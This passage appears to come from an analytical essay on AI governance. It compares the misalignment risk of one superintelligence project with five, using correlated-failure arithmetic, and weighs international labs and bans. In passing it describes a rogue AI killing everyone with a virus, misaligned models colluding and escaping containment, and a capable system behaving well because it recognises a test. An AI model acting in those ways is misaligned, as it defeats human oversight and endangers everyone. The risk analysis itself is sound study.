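The 5% doesn't include the risk of a coup. If there were also a 10% chance that a small group would seize an aligned system, the single project's total risk would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%. That is worse than the five projects, unless one bad system is enough for disaster. If one is enough, the single project remains safer until the chance of a coup reaches about 38%. This assumes that nobody could seize power with any of the five, but somebody might, especially if one project got far ahead of the others.

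The five projects would not be fully independent either. They would use similar methods and data, and hire one another's staff. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared feature of their designs makes them all succeed or all fail together, and a 50% chance that their results are independent. Each project still has a 10% chance of failing. If one bad system is enough for disaster, the risk becomes

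0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.41 ≈ 0.25.

If one good system is enough for safety, the risk becomes

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05.

Shared failures reduce the first risk from 41% to about 25%, because failures that happen together affect fewer of the possible futures. They raise the second from 0.001% to 5%, because a flaw that ruins one system often ruins the systems meant to stop it. The five projects are then no safer than the single one, even under the assumption that favours them most. If the five always succeeded or failed together, their risk would be 10% under both assumptions, and the slower single project would be safer.

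In the half-shared case, the correlation between any two projects' failures is 0.5. The errors of Kohli's nine language models had an average correlation of 0.391. If alignment failures were as correlated as those errors, the two risks would be about 29% and 3.9%. Kohli measured mistakes about what sentences mean, not how often superintelligences would share a dangerous goal. The result does show that a moderate overlap can remove most of the protection that having many projects seems to give.

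Shared flaws are a problem for several of the plural designs. Companies that adapted the same base model would inherit its flaws. Laboratories that shared all their safety research, as Bengio's might, would share its mistakes. Projects would be best protected if they exchanged warnings but trained their systems in different ways, though this would cost more and might leave some of them with worse methods.

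### Evidence that could help to decide

Researchers could test how well good systems restrain bad ones by giving attackers and defenders equally capable AIs. They could measure how often the defenders protected a simulated power grid, then give the attackers one more AI and repeat the test. Results from computer security might not apply to biology, however, because defenders can repair software in minutes but need far longer to make and distribute a vaccine. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a rogue AI might kill everybody with a virus or an enormous cobalt bomb before the others could react. If such weapons are feasible and nothing can stop them in time, a single bad system could kill everybody no matter how many good ones there are.

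Researchers could measure collusion by placing a deliberately misaligned model among ordinary ones and recording whether the others report it, ignore it or join in. Several laboratories could measure shared failures by training models on different data with different methods and looking for the same hidden faults. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which suggests that the overlap may grow as models improve. A system far more capable than today's might behave well in any of these tests because it recognised that it was being tested.

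The gap between the leading projects also matters. If the first superintelligence arrives a year before the second and improves itself quickly, the other four projects will have no way to restrain it. The world would then have a single system from a hurried project, with a 10% chance of misalignment instead of 5%. If the leaders stay within a few weeks of each other and progress is gradual, several comparable systems are more likely to exist at once.

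The 5% figure for the single project also needs evidence. A monopoly makes a pause possible, but its managers may not want one. Forethought notes that if a government merges its companies to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a larger lead. A useful early sign would be whether a merged or publicly controlled project ever delayed a model for safety reasons even though the delay put it at a real disadvantage.

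### Building none

These comparisons all assume that engineers have a good chance of making a superintelligence safe. If each of the five projects instead had a 90% chance of failure, the overall risk would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, even if their failures were independent and one good system were enough. A slower single project that reduced its own risk to 80% would be worse still. Both risks are so high that it would be sensible not to build a superintelligence at all.

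People who oppose any project to build superintelligence object to MAGIC's proposed exemption from its own limit on training. They argue that the limit exists because nobody knows how to build such a system safely, and an international laboratory knows no more about that than a private one. Guards and isolated computers will not protect anyone from a system that can get past them. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it is harmless, countries will want exemptions for their own important projects, and if it is so high that exceeding it might be fatal, MAGIC should not exceed it either. A rule that binds everyone is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts a favoured group.

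Hausenloy and colleagues can reply that MAGIC would stop if its researchers could not prove the next model safe. That would answer the objection if the managers kept to the rule, but somebody would have to judge the proofs, and members who had paid for the project for ten years would be impatient for results. The objection is stronger against Forethought's coalition, which would probably bring AGI sooner.

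Turchin and Denkenberger reject a ban on AI as "immoral and ineffective". They think it would probably help only bad actors, and that only a powerful world government could enforce it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why rivals might restrain themselves. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race threatens the survival of both sides, through war or loss of control. They call this a trust dilemma because, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Reliable inspections might then be enough, without heavy penalties. But a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would still have a reason to cheat.

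Even a successful ban might only postpone the choice between one system and many, since better algorithms would gradually make the ban harder to enforce. The value of the delay would depend on alignment research. If ten years of work on weaker models reduced each project's chance of failure from 90% to 10%, the earlier calculation would apply again. If the work failed, governments would face the same odds, with more people able to build a superintelligence.
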